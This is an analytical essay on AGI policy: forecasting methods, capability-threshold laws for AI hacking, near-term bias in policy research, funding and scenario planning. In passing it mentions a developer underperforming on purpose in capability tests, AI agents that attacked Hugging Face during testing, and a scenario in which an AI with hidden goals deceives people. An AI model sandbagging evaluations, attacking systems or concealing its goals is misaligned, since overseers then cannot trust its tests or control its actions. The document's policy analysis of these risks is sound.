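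The testers would need to switch off any training that makes the model refuse to hack, since criminals might find a way around it. They would also need to make enough attempts. If they made 50, the law would apply at 10 successes. A model with a true success rate of 15 percent would reach 10 by luck about one time in five, and one with a true success rate of 25 percent would fall short about one time in six. With 500 attempts, each error would happen less than 1 percent of the time, but the attempts would cost ten times as much.

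The legislature would still have to choose who runs the test. The developer would have a reason to try less hard as the model gets close to 20 percent, while the agency would need skilled staff, whom the IST respondents say the government lacks. Hospitals will also improve their defences, so the law should name the ability being tested and let the agency update the simulated network every year.

The invented law also has a serious gap. It restricts customers' access, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. To cover such a case, the legislature would need another rule about how developers isolate models while testing them.

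These problems are difficult, but engineers and lawyers know how to work on them. A court could decide whether a company had broken this law, but it would have much more trouble applying one that took effect "when AGI arrives".

Even if the agency names an ability, however, it still needs forecasts. If it needs two years to hire and train its testers, it has to guess now whether models will pass 20 percent in 2027 or 2035. Lawfare, a national-security publication, similarly argues that even a delay in the arrival of superintelligence would change which policies make sense. The forecast for hacking is at least easier to check, because everyone can see whether a model passed the test.

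A list of thresholds will also miss any danger that nobody thought to include, and it is little help to a treasury estimating income tax revenue if AI can do most desk work. AGI can be useful for that kind of planning without a precise definition. The treasury could estimate how revenue would change if employers needed half as many accountants and lawyers, and the result would be much the same whether or not experts agreed to call the cause AGI.

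### Too credulous or too sceptical?

Horowitz and Kahn think that politicians have taken AGI talk too seriously, but their examples are weaker than they look. They quote Senator Richard Blumenthal saying that AGI was "here and now" and that the latest prediction was one to three years, but leave out that he called the date "the 64 billion dollar question". The Senate bill they mention would create a Pentagon committee on AGI, which is a small precaution for something that might never happen. The commission they cite, which recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, can only advise Congress.

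In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin makes the broader charge that Washington's strategy reflects a belief in a decisive race to AGI, in which the winner gains a permanent advantage. A presidential order in November 2025 did compare its task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the order was about using AI in scientific research, which a government might want to speed up even if it thought AGI was impossible.

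In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that the people who warned that AGI was near gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He suggests that this may partly explain why Pete Hegseth treated Anthropic so aggressively. This is plausible, but Marcus offers no statement from Hegseth or anyone close to him to support it.

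Ursula von der Leyen's claim that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 is a clearer case of credulity, if her critics are right that the Commission took the claim from company executives.

On the other side, nearly all respondents to the IST survey agreed that the national-security community underestimates the pace of AI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, says that until recently military strategists and foreign-policy experts could laugh at people who took AGI seriously. Both sources report impressions of colleagues rather than measurements.

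The two charges often concern different people or different beliefs.

| Who makes the charge | Whom they mean | What they think those people get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Legislators and the makers of US strategy on China | They pay too much attention to AGI and adopt existing AI too slowly |
| AI Now | The Biden and Trump administrations | They believe the companies' promises |
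| Marcus | The White House and the Pentagon's leaders | They trust unreliable language models |
| Most IST respondents | Their colleagues in national security | They underestimate how fast AI is improving |
| Some IST respondents | National-security leaders | They overestimate present systems and underestimate how hard these are to integrate |

Horowitz and Kahn could therefore agree with much of what the IST respondents say. They think Washington takes AGI too seriously but makes too little use of the AI it already has. An official might likewise seem credulous when repeating a company's date for AGI in a speech, then sceptical when approving a ten-year staffing plan that assumes nothing will change.

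Critics also call people "credulous" for believing either the industry's promises or its warnings. AI Now distrusts both. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* is mainly about the warnings. It describes a BBC presenter who could only say "Wow" when Geoffrey Hinton called a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction "not unreasonable", and it criticises the media for ignoring critics or putting them in a "sceptics box". Trump has dismissed the warnings while praising data centres, so AI Now could call him credulous about the benefits and Coxon could call him far too sceptical about the danger.

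But some of the disagreement is real. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero, while the typical IST respondent sees an even chance by 2032. Lindsay means a single system that exceeds people in all areas, which is a stricter standard than IST's human-level system, but that difference is too small to explain the gap between the forecasts. If he is right, most of the officials IST surveyed are badly wrong about a subject they deal with in their jobs.

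Lindsay's confidence is hard to justify. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a strict definition of AGI, and its median of 2050 applies only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Even after allowing for the chance that they never do, the panel's answers imply a probability of about 40 percent by 2050, and it would be surprising if nearly all of that probability fell in the last nine years before 2050. His main argument is that computers do not care about anything and so cannot supply the judgment that war and policy need. That may be a good reason to keep a general in charge of a battle, but an AI system could probably do most of a tax lawyer's work without caring about anything.

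## Why policy research favours the near term

Policy research has a *near-term orientation*, meaning that it tends to study existing systems and decisions due within a few years. Researchers who expect rapid progress in AI may still work this way because clients often want advice about software they are about to buy, many grants are short, and referees trust measurements more than forecasts.

Nobody seems to have measured well how strongly policy research favours the near term. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) counted publications in Web of Science, a database of academic journals, and found that education, ethics and ChatGPT were central keywords. But a keyword doesn't show whether an article is about schools today or in 2040, and the database leaves out most think-tank reports. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) sorted 13 documents from international bodies into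 themes, but these were policies and guidelines, not research. Two people could produce a useful count by independently recording which AI systems and which years each of 400 randomly chosen think-tank reports covers. That sample would give the near-term share to within about five percentage points.

Until somebody does this, the claim that policy research favours the near term rests on researchers' impressions and the incentives they face. Some observers have the opposite impression, that AGI gets too much attention and money.

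### Clients and calendars

RAND's *How We're Funded* lists the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency among the clients that commissioned projects active in the 2025 financial year. An emergency agency that must renew a software contract in March has little use for a June report on AI in 2040. By contrast, no client paid for RAND's review of AGI forecasts. Clients do sometimes ask about the distant future, as the Pentagon did in 2016 when it asked JASON about AGI.

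Election and budget calendars also favour the near term. Members of the US House face voters every two years, and campaigning left them only a few working days in September 2026. Budgets run longer, but often not long enough. The Pentagon plans spending five years ahead, so a plan starting in 2027 ends in 2031, a year before the median date IST survey respondents gave for human-level AI. If Ursula von der Leyen is right about what the EU expected when negotiating its current seven-year budget, nobody then had much reason to set money aside for advanced AI.

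Military equipment lasts so long that it gives policy research a reason to look beyond the near term. Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, notes that the US plans to fly the B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s. Anyone choosing software for that aircraft has to think decades ahead. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank where Baum works, says that some military and national-security communities already pay attention to long-term AI.

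### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term *policy window* for the brief period in which a proposal's supporters can get it adopted. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of American health and transport policy, he described three largely independent processes. People come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections or changes in public mood alter what politicians want. A window opens when the three come together. It closes when news coverage shifts to other subjects, the people in office change, or politicians feel they have done enough.

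Some policy windows open on schedule, for example when a law is about to expire, and others follow an accident or an election. Politicians mostly choose from proposals that specialists have already prepared. Kingdon thought a proposal was more likely to survive among specialists if it was technically workable, fitted their values and seemed acceptable to politicians and the public. It is hard to show that a plan for controlling superintelligence is technically workable, because nobody knows what the system would be like.

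Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 opened at least a small policy window. Ted Lieu already had a kill-switch bill to promote, but a researcher who started writing that week would have been too late. Researchers are therefore tempted to work on windows that are easier to predict. For example, the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026, so a paper about renewing it had an audience and a deadline, whereas nobody can predict when the window for AGI policy will open.

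But unpredictable policy windows also benefit people who prepare for unlikely events. Bernie Sanders had announced his ban on superintelligence five days before Coxon resigned. Members of the European Parliament had a similar advantage when ChatGPT appeared, because the AI Act was still unfinished.

### Who pays, and for what

Many grants pay for a product that the funder describes in advance. Ohio State's *Event Recap*, a summary of funding open to the university's researchers, lists an offer of $300,000 to $1 million from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences for methods that detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. An applicant can plan experiments on existing models, but promising a finding about systems that nobody has built is much riskier, and a failed project may keep the applicant from getting the next grant.

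General support leaves researchers freer to choose their subjects, and some of the largest sums come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. One of its programmes funds safety research and policy work to prepare society for advanced AI. In its call for proposals on AI governance, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, it says that rapid progress could plausibly lead to humanity's permanent disempowerment or extinction. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records another $11.5 million over two years for a think tank that works on AI standards and international governance.

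This money tends to support research on more advanced AI and more extreme outcomes than most government contracts do, but it does not always pay for research about the distant future. Coefficient Giving also gave Epoch AI $2.7 million for a public tracker of data centres and $70,000 for a mathematics benchmark, both of which measure what exists now. A funder that expects AGI in the 2030s has good reason to want accurate measurements in 2026. A grant's length is also a poor guide to the period its research covers, since a two-year grant can pay for a study of 2045.

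Many think tanks get money from several kinds of funders. CSET's *Funding Policy* shows that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at Georgetown University, has received money from the Hewlett, Rockefeller and Sloan foundations. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Scale AI each gave between $15,000 and $199,999. Foundations with such broad interests probably don't consistently push researchers toward either the near or the long term. Companies could push in either direction, since a company might want research that supports light rules for its existing products, or research that persuades governments to prepare for the AGI it hopes to sell.

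The philanthropic money also depends on the AI industry. The technology news site TNW pointed out in September 2026 that AI safety funding comes from the same few companies, through founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets. Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows at nonprofits. If AI progress stalled and the companies lost value, there would probably be less money to study advanced AI, and government clients would have more influence over what researchers study.

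### Evidence and reputation

Regulators and referees prefer evidence that others can check, which is much easier to get for existing systems. In medicine, the most rigorous studies often test models that are already out of date. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications and found that only 2.5 percent used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication, compared with 3 months for the median preprint (a paper posted before peer review).

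Trials seem to lag mainly because they test model families that developers have stopped updating, rather than because trials take a long time. Sixty-two percent of the randomised trials tested such a family, compared with 16 percent of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, the trials were no further behind than other designs, though this finding is tentative because only 22 trials were in that group. If it is right, researchers could get much more current evidence by testing newer models.

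A forecast that sounds extreme can also damage a researcher's reputation. A senior House Democrat said that extreme predictions undermine the credibility of those who make them, and parts of the scientific press had expressed similar views. In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The Washington Post quoted critics who thought such claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, cites both pieces.

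Ethan Mollick, a management professor, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing in 2024 that very few of the organisations he spoke to were planning for continued improvement in AI, even when they planned a decade ahead. He thought most people found superintelligence far-fetched and would always choose to plan for nothing if the alternative was to plan for superintelligence.

A ministry analyst will seldom be blamed for not mentioning AGI, even if it arrives, but one who predicts it by 2030 can be embarrassingly wrong in 2031. For a researcher who depends on donors worried about advanced AI, a bold forecast may instead help. These are impressions, and nobody seems to have measured how bold forecasts affect careers.

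### The cost of delay

Even research on the newest systems starts to go out of date before anyone uses it. If AI capability, by some measure, doubles every d months, and a decision relies on a test done T months earlier, the best systems at the time of the decision will be 2^(T/d) times as capable as the ones tested. METR first estimated that AI's time horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would be about 6 times as long after a delay of 18 months. If it doubles every four months, which is closer to the recent rate, it would be about 23 times as long.

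An 18-month delay is realistic. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the average time between a model's release and the publication of a medical study naming it grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in spring 2026. To stay within a factor of two, researchers and officials would have to get from test to decision in four to seven months.

A biology trial illustrates both the problem and the limits of the formula. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models help beginners with laboratory work similar to making a virus. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, such as growing human cells and assembling DNA. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google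 DeepMind and OpenAI.

The models did not clearly help people complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them, compared with five of the 76 without. People with models got further through nearly every procedure and did better at growing cells (69 versus 55 percent), though the difference in growing cells could be due to chance. Because so few people in either group completed the core tasks, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on them. The trial is therefore weak evidence that even the models of 2025 were harmless.

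Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began. By the formula, the best models had become two to four times as capable in that time. For an official who consults the trial at the end of 2026, 18 months after it began, the formula gives an increase of 6 to 23 times.

These factors come from METR's mostly technical tasks, and a model with a longer time horizon may not be any better at helping someone handle a pipette. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because they needed to see somebody do the work. The part of the result that reflects this need may hold for years. But the models also recommended wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors.

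Hong and colleagues let participants use new models as companies released them, and put "mid-2025" in their title. Many researchers are less careful. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models and estimated that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The median paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The gap was about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizons differ about fivefold.

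Most of the papers did not give test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate them. Among papers that did give a date, the distance was only a third as large. Gringras and Salahshoor also don't know how many of the conclusions would change if someone repeated the tests with a better model.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, suggests that delay becomes a problem when researchers test a much older system but make claims about what AI can do now. A 500-day-old study may still be the best evidence of what a particular hospital programme achieved. But a minister who asks what AI can do now needs a forecast, even for a decision due this month, because the available evidence describes last year's models.

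### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) called the division between near-term and long-term research a mistake. One community worked on immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, and another on less certain ones, such as AI with broad superhuman abilities. The paper argued that each needs the other, because policies and collaborations that begin now could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and people working on present problems could use the other community's forecasts and contingency plans.

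Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because researchers were using them for four different things: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects will come, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The following examples, with rough ratings, show how the four meanings can differ.

| Research subject | AI involved | When the effects come | Certainty | Scale |
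|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in software that screens job applicants | Existing | Now | High | Moderate |
| How face recognition will have changed privacy by 2050 | Existing | Decades away | Low | Large |
| AI agents that shut down hospital networks | Existing or slightly better | Within a few years | Medium | Large |
| Loss of control over a superintelligence | Far more advanced | Disputed | Very low | Extreme |

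Face recognition is a near-term technology with long-term effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such subjects because they fit neither the "near-term" nor the "long-term" label. Loss of control over a superintelligence is usually called a long-term subject, but someone who expects human-level AI by 2032 may think it belongs in a ten-year plan written today.

The labels can also make people misunderstand each other. In 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two communities may be divided by a deeper disagreement over whether to study the most certain effects or the most extreme ones. This fits how research is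 funded, since agencies with decisions to make usually need certainty, while philanthropies such as Coefficient Giving care more about extreme outcomes.

Baum was more concerned about what both communities left out. He defined near-term AI as systems that exist or have a clear path to being built, and long-term AI as systems with at least human-level general intelligence. The medium term lies between them, and he knew of only two earlier publications devoted to it. One was *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), by Edward Parson and colleagues. Harvard Law School's summary of the paper describes a period in which AI transforms societies while remaining mostly under human control.

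Baum suggested that both communities might consider the medium term important. For example, people worried about autonomous weapons would want to know whether later systems could tell soldiers from civilians, and people worried about AGI would want to study the period in which companies build it. But he admitted that the medium term might instead be a "dead zone", too uncertain for one community and too insignificant for the other.

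The kind of AI that Baum's definitions would have classed as medium-term in 2020 has arguably arrived. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 depended on advances that nobody could count on in 2020, and they would not qualify as AGI under most definitions. A think tank that had studied such agents in 2020 would have had six years to work out how companies should isolate them.

*Bridging the gap* proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for an agreement between people who support the same decision for different reasons. Someone worried about hospital networks this winter and someone worried about superintelligence could both support independent testing of models. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives another reason to cooperate, arguing that AI's present social and political harms could make other threats to humanity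 worse.

### The case for near-term work

People who expect AGI soon can still have reason to study existing systems, because the harms are real and officials can often do something about them. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes the group's research on language models during elections in Germany and Switzerland. In that research, safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. An election authority can check such a finding and ask the company behind the model to fix the problem before the next vote.

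Near-term work can also build institutions that will be useful however AI develops. Baum notes that many policy institutions are durable. An agency that investigates chatbot errors in 2026 may have the staff, legal powers and company contacts to investigate a much more capable system in 2032. But it can do so only if its powers also cover models that companies are still testing.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng was more sceptical. He compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem he said we cannot work on productively because we have never set foot on the planet. This argument was stronger in 2015 than it is now, because researchers can now study deception and escapes from test environments in existing models, though they don't know how much these models resemble a future superintelligence.

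### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

AlgorithmWatch also argues that concern about AGI takes attention and money away from the harms AI causes now. Critics call this the distraction argument. A House of Lords committee gave a similar warning, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated but said that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

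Loi and colleagues mainly criticise *longtermism*, which they describe as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a virtually unlimited number of future people gives a result that outweighs any harm to people alive today. Loi and colleagues object that the 1 percent is a personal judgment, not a measured frequency, and that human rights do not fit into such a calculation. They add that companies benefit when the debate is about distant dangers that don't threaten their present business.

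As evidence of influence, they cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research and a fellowship it funded, which placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

The criticism of multiplying by unlimited future people is fair, but concern about AGI does not depend on that calculation. Someone who expects AGI by 2032 and sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe can want to prepare for the sake of people alive now. The money and the fellowship are evidence of influence, but to show distraction, Loi and colleagues would need to know what Heinrich's office would otherwise have worked on and where the $336 million would have gone. Donors who fear extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics rather than on protecting people from biased algorithms.

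*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds similar gaps. In one version of the distraction argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and more investment would not necessarily mean less attention to present harms. The paper does accept that technology executives could distract from these harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation instead.

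The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than a catastrophe.

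One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was nearly statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Overall, the experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make members of the public stop caring about bias or job losses.

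The experiments are much weaker evidence about officials than about voters. Voters can worry about two issues at once, but ministers and think tanks have to divide limited time and money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

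If ControlAI chose at random which British MPs to brief first, researchers could compare how many parliamentary questions the briefed and unbriefed MPs asked about deepfakes, biased algorithms and jobs. Fewer questions from the briefed MPs would support AlgorithmWatch's argument.

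## Which AI futures get studied

Official planners have started to study rapid progress. In June 2026 the UK government published five scenarios for 2030, and in one of them AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. But the fastest scenarios rarely come with a probability, and official budget projections usually follow one central path that leaves them out.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers, published *AI Scenarios 2030* in 2026. The table compares it with the report on Europe and AGI by Negele and colleagues and with *AI 2027*, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025.

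| Study | End year | Fastest path considered | Probability given | Does AI speed up AI research? | Decision it should inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | 2030, with brief notes on 2040 | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | None | Yes, and this sets off the fastest scenario | Any British policy that AI might affect |
| Negele and colleagues | 2040 | AGI between 2030 and 2040, or sooner | A "non-trivial" chance of AGI before 2030 | Yes, as a possibility | Whether the EU should commission a report on preparing for AGI |
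| *AI 2027* | 2027 for the main story | Vastly superhuman AI around the end of 2027 | None for the story as a whole | Yes, it drives the plot | None in particular |

The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has also published scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from a stall to an acceleration.

Economic projections leave less room for surprises. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for the US Congress, builds its ten-year outlook around one central path, and in early 2026 it expected AI to raise productivity growth only modestly. A budget needs a single revenue figure, but a single path hides how much economists disagree. Negele and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who expects AI to add 1.1 to 1.6 percent to GDP over ten years, and others who expect growth well above 10 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, an economy would be 2.6 times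 as large after a decade.

### Britain's five scenarios

GO-Science made its first set of scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it, and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. GO-Science removed those that seemed incoherent, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. GO-Science did not publish its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* until April 2025.

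For the 2026 set, GO-Science treated job losses as a sixth uncertainty, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty, and the table shows four of the six scores. A high security score means that AI stays under control and misuse is limited.

| Scenario | Capability | Security | Adoption | Job losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
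| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

GO-Science wants departments to test their policies against all five scenarios. Suppose the justice ministry plans to recruit 2,000 trainee paralegals by 2031. In Slow Burn, AI replaces some of the most junior staff, but most of the plan still works. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most remote work from 2029, and entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors. The ministry might then decide to recruit half of the trainees now and review the rest of the plan in 2028. It can make this decision without knowing which scenario is more likely.

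The set has some important gaps. Take-Off is the only scenario with very fast progress, and nearly everything in it goes wrong at once: the leading AI system has hidden goals, the United States and China are in an arms race, and unemployment rises above recession levels. If a department's plan fails in Take-Off, officials can't easily tell whether it failed because AI was so capable or because AI was deceiving people. A sixth scenario, with equally fast progress but AI that stays under control, would help them find out.

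No scenario combines very capable AI with slow adoption either, though GO-Science acknowledges that this could happen if laws, organisations or public attitudes hold AI back. People who expect AI to spread slowly would probably consider it the most realistic of the futures in which AI advances rapidly.

None of the scenarios reflects the view that AI has already peaked. Even in Slow Burn, progress slows only after 2028, and by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. GO-Science may be right that such gains are very likely, but a set of scenarios meant to challenge assumptions should probably include one in which they don't happen.

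### RAND's review of AGI forecasts

Sarma and colleagues compared four ways of forecasting AGI in their April 2026 review for RAND, and added company investment as an indirect signal.

| Method | Result | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | Median of 2047 | Researchers have no track record of predicting AGI |
| Crowd forecasts | About 2033 on Metaculus | Sites need a narrow, checkable definition, which probably makes the dates earlier |
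| Models based on computing power | About 2050 in a 2020 model, about 2030 with newer data | Nobody knows how much computing AGI needs |
| Extending trends | AI that completes week-long tasks by the late 2020s, or by early 2027 on the recent trend | Trends cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus |
| Company investment | More than $300 billion a year | Companies may be spending for fear of falling behind |

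The best-known model based on computing power is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors*. It estimates how much computation the human brain performs, and from that, how much it would take to train an AI system with similar abilities. It then projects when somebody could afford that much, given falling hardware prices, more efficient algorithms and larger budgets.

Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, which makes the model's forecast of when AGI will arrive much less certain if computing grows slowly. If the supply of useful computing grows by a factor of g each year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of F moves the forecast by log F / log g years. A thousandfold error therefore moves the date by three years if computing grows tenfold a year, and by about ten years if it only doubles.

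Sarma and colleagues consider the general shift toward earlier dates a strong signal because several independent methods show it, but the methods are probably less independent than they seem. A Metaculus user may have read METR's results, the latest survey of researchers and a chief executive's forecast before choosing a date, so some of the agreement comes from counting the same evidence twice. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can cause them to make the same mistakes.

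They rate growth in computing power and investment as robust signals. They have medium confidence that larger models will keep bringing gains as they have in the past, and low confidence in specific dates and economic forecasts. By these ratings, a ministry has good reason to believe that forecasters now expect AGI earlier than they did in 2020, but little reason to plan around 2033 in particular.

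The biggest gap they find is that nobody can check these forecasts against the outcome, because AGI has not arrived. An analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed. Forecasts of nearer events are easier to check. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of AI test scores and found that both AI researchers and superforecasters had underestimated progress. By the second year the AI researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

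Small teams build the most influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. The tests that forecasters rely on also have problems. GPT-4 could often supply a missing answer option in a well-known exam for AI models, which suggests that it may have seen the exam in training. OpenAI paid for a prominent mathematics test and had access to most of its problems, but the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's score. Very few models cover how a new AI capability would affect the economy.

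Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations. Three are mainly for officials:

- Use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around one date.
- Decide in advance which developments would prompt a review of existing plans.
- Ask forecasters how the outcome would change under different policies, such as more or less public investment.

The other five would improve the forecasts themselves. Sarma and colleagues want funders to support both a wider range of methods and independent attempts to find faults in leading models. They also want continuous testing of AI by organisations outside the AI companies, monitoring that is faster than annual reports, and better measurement by the companies of how much AI speeds up their own research.

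The second recommendation is the most useful for a government that can't agree about AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that officials should reconsider any plan based on slow progress if AI automates more than half of AI research. They are wary of making the government's response automatic, because AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable and policy changed little. The trigger would therefore start a review rather than impose a law.

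The right time to act also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in the laboratory, since a dangerous model poses a risk before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until there are signs of job losses, but a government has to build the system for paying it years earlier.

The review mostly assumes that AI investment and progress will continue, and it does not work out what would happen if both stalled. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text, which is awkward because those companies influence the forecasts it reviews. The RAND researchers chose the structure, checked every citation and corrected the mistakes they found, including references to papers that did not exist. They saw no sign that the models' errors favoured one side. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI arrives within a few years, many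 of the preparations they recommend will come too late.

### The case for European attention

Negele and colleagues argue only that AGI is plausible enough in the near term to deserve "significant attention" from European policymakers, not that it is likely by a particular year.

Policy communities begin with other people's forecasts. A 2023 review by Epoch AI covered forecasts of *transformative AI*, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasts from explicit models gave it about an 8 percent chance by 2030 and 27 percent by 2050. Forecasts based on people's overall judgment gave about 25 percent by 2030 and 57 percent by 2050. The estimate a ministry gets therefore depends greatly on which forecasts it uses, but even the lower figures are too high to ignore.

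Negele and colleagues then look for anything that would stop AI progress before AGI. They consider the data, computing power and algorithms that go into making AI.

Data seemed likely to run out first, because by late 2024 developers were already using most of the good text on the internet. But models can now also learn from their own attempts at a problem, as long as something can check the answer. This works well for programming and mathematics. It may work less well for tax advice, since an assistant trained on American returns may not be able to handle Belgian ones.

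The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and electricity is probably the main obstacle to further growth. One projection is that AI data centres will need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity. Negele and colleagues think this growth may slow, but that before 2030 companies could still train a model with about 1,000 times as much computing power as the largest model of 2025.

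Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Computing power grows about fivefold a year, so the effective computing power behind AI grows about 14-fold a year. AI itself might speed this up. Negele and colleagues cite a theoretical study that found a 40 percent chance that automated research could compress three years of progress into four months. They also cite interviews with eight AI researchers, who agreed that AI could in theory automate the main engineering tasks but disagreed widely about when this would happen and how much difference it would make.

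Negele and colleagues conclude that no single obstacle clearly rules out AGI in the near term. This is reasonable, but several small obstacles could still add up to a large one. If the yearly growth factors for computing and algorithms both fell by half, to 2.5 and 1.4, both would keep growing, but after five years the resources behind AI would be about 1,000 times smaller than on the present trend. More resources may also not be enough. Negele and colleagues note that, according to the International AI Safety Report, AGI may require several fundamental breakthroughs.

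Their argument is strong enough to support their recommendation that the president of the European Commission request a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A report is cheap, so it could be worth having even if the chance of AGI by 2035 were only 5 percent. The same evidence would be a much weaker argument for spending hundreds of billions of euros on data centres.

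### What changes when a rapid scenario is left out

An invented example shows how leaving out a scenario can change a decision. A government is choosing between waiting, building its own capacity to test AI, and imposing strict limits on AI development. The table gives the total cost of each choice, including any harm it fails to prevent, if AI progress is slow, steady or rapid.

| Choice | Slow | Steady | Rapid |
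|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Building testing capacity | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Strict limits | 8 | 5 | 4 |

A choice's *regret* is how much greater its loss is than that of the best choice in the same scenario. If progress is rapid, for example, strict limits lead to a loss of 4 and waiting leads to a loss of 20, so waiting has a regret of 16. A cautious government might pick the choice whose largest regret in any scenario is smallest.

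| Choice | Regret if slow | Regret if steady | Regret if rapid | Largest, slow and steady only | Largest, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Building testing capacity | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
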